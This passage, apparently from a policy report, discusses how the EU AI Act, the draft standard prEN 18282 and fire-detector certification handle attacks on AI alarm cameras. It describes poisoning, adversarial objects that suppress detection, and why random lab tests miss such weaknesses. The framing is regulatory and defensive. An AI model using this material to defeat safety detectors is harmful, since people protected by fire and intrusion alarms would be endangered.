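| AI that controls the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre | High-risk | Named example under critical infrastructure |
| The same AI in an ordinary warehouse | Probably not high-risk | Neither route applies |
| Camera that stops a robot when a person comes too close | High-risk if the machinery law requires outside assessment | Safety component of a machine |
| Face check at a turnstile | Probably not high-risk as biometrics | The person takes part knowingly |
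| Smart door lock | Depends on the design | A failure may endanger people |

The turnstile entry follows SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's reading of the draft. The first two entries show that the law's boundary has little to do with the attacks, since the same model with the same weaknesses may need documented protection against poisoning in one building but not in another. Even the data centre case is uncertain, because the example mentions a system that controls the fire alarm, and a camera that only sends a signal to such a system might be a separate product.

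Law firms emphasise different sides of the draft guidelines. SRD Rechtsanwälte note that the failure-based definition captures systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category a narrow gateway, because a system must meet several conditions at once. Both are right, since a broad definition of "safety component" does not make a warehouse critical infrastructure. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Skadden expects in its *AI Act Update* (2026) that they will influence regulators. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026.

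Manufacturers have more time to comply than the original Act allowed. According to Arthur Cox, the rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Arthur Cox and datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* both give 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force. A data centre that buys an AI fire alarm system today may therefore use it for more than a year before the cybersecurity requirements apply.

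### The draft standard and its status

The contents of prEN 18282 resemble a security manual more than a product test. For each type of attack, CEN-CENELEC set out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve it, and to limit its effects. A later part on testing has separate clauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, leaks of confidential data and exercises in which a team plays the attacker. In adversarial tests, testers have to state what they assume the attacker knows, which would help readers of a test report tell a black-box result from a white-box one.

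The draft also lets manufacturers replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure, provided they justify it in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC state that nobody can eliminate all the risks and that the standard doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. This is realistic given the record of published defences. Two compliant smoke detectors could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist the same attack.

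As of October 2026, prEN 18282 is still a draft, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. National bodies collected comments over the summer, in Germany until 15 July according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC don't seem to have announced the result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a shortcut for AI standards, where a draft that passes the comment stage skips the final vote and the comments go into the next version. A Lithuanian project page for prEN 18282 still lists a final vote, so it is unclear whether the shortcut applies. If it does, objections to the narrow definition of adversarial examples might not change the first edition.

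A manufacturer that follows a published standard can presume that its product meets the corresponding requirements only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. Until then, guides such as AESIA's, which isn't binding, may be the closest thing to official advice.

### Test fires and attackers

Fire-detector tests come from a different tradition. BRE worked with the Fire Industry Association and manufacturers to develop repeatable tests for video flame and smoke detectors, both on the bench and with real test fires in open spaces. BRE writes in its undated summary that no robust methods for certifying these detectors existed at the time. The tests measure whether the product detects a fire, which matters most to a buyer, but they don't include anyone trying to prevent detection.

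A test of this kind can miss a weakness that an attacker would find. Suppose an object could stand in 1,000 places in a camera's view and would suppress the alarm in three of them. A laboratory that tries 20 places at random has a 5.8% chance of hitting one of the three, and it would need test fires with the object in about 230 random places to raise that chance to 50%. An attacker with a copy of the product can try all 1,000.

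Security laboratories already certify locks and safes by attacking them with tools for a set time and rating them on how long they hold. An equivalent test for AI detectors would give testers a fixed number of days, a stated level of access and a budget for printed objects, then report how many crossings or fires the product still detected. It is unclear whether any current certification scheme for fire or security products tests the trained model this way. CNPP's in-house method for the digital risks of connected devices may come close, but its title doesn't show whether testers attack the model or only the network connection and passwords.

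In their *Review of EU and international standards* (2026), Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues searched 886 published and draft standards for ones useful to safety-critical AI on small devices. They selected two for close study, ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2, which cover assessing the robustness of neural networks. All 886 came from five committees for artificial intelligence, information security and software testing, none of which writes standards for fire detectors or intruder alarms. Applying this work to detectors would require someone to combine the two fields, for instance by adding a robustness assessment to a test with real fires.

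Opinions differ on how urgent the threat is. ETSI, whose members include many manufacturers, writes that many theoretical attacks are "of academic interest only" because attackers lack a motive or a reward. Its real-world cases involve advertisement blockers, malware and generated media, not alarm cameras. AESIA, a regulator, considers all high-risk systems exposed and their protection mandatory. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated attacks under real-world conditions and that these attacks are steadily becoming more sophisticated.

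Researchers' demonstrations show that an attack is possible, while ETSI asks whether criminals would bother, so the two sides are partly addressing different questions. ETSI's argument about motives is only partly convincing for alarm systems. A burglar has an obvious reward for defeating an alarm, but he also has easier methods than attacking the model, such as putting paint on the lens. Certification schemes should test for paint, cut cables and default passwords before they add attacks on the model.
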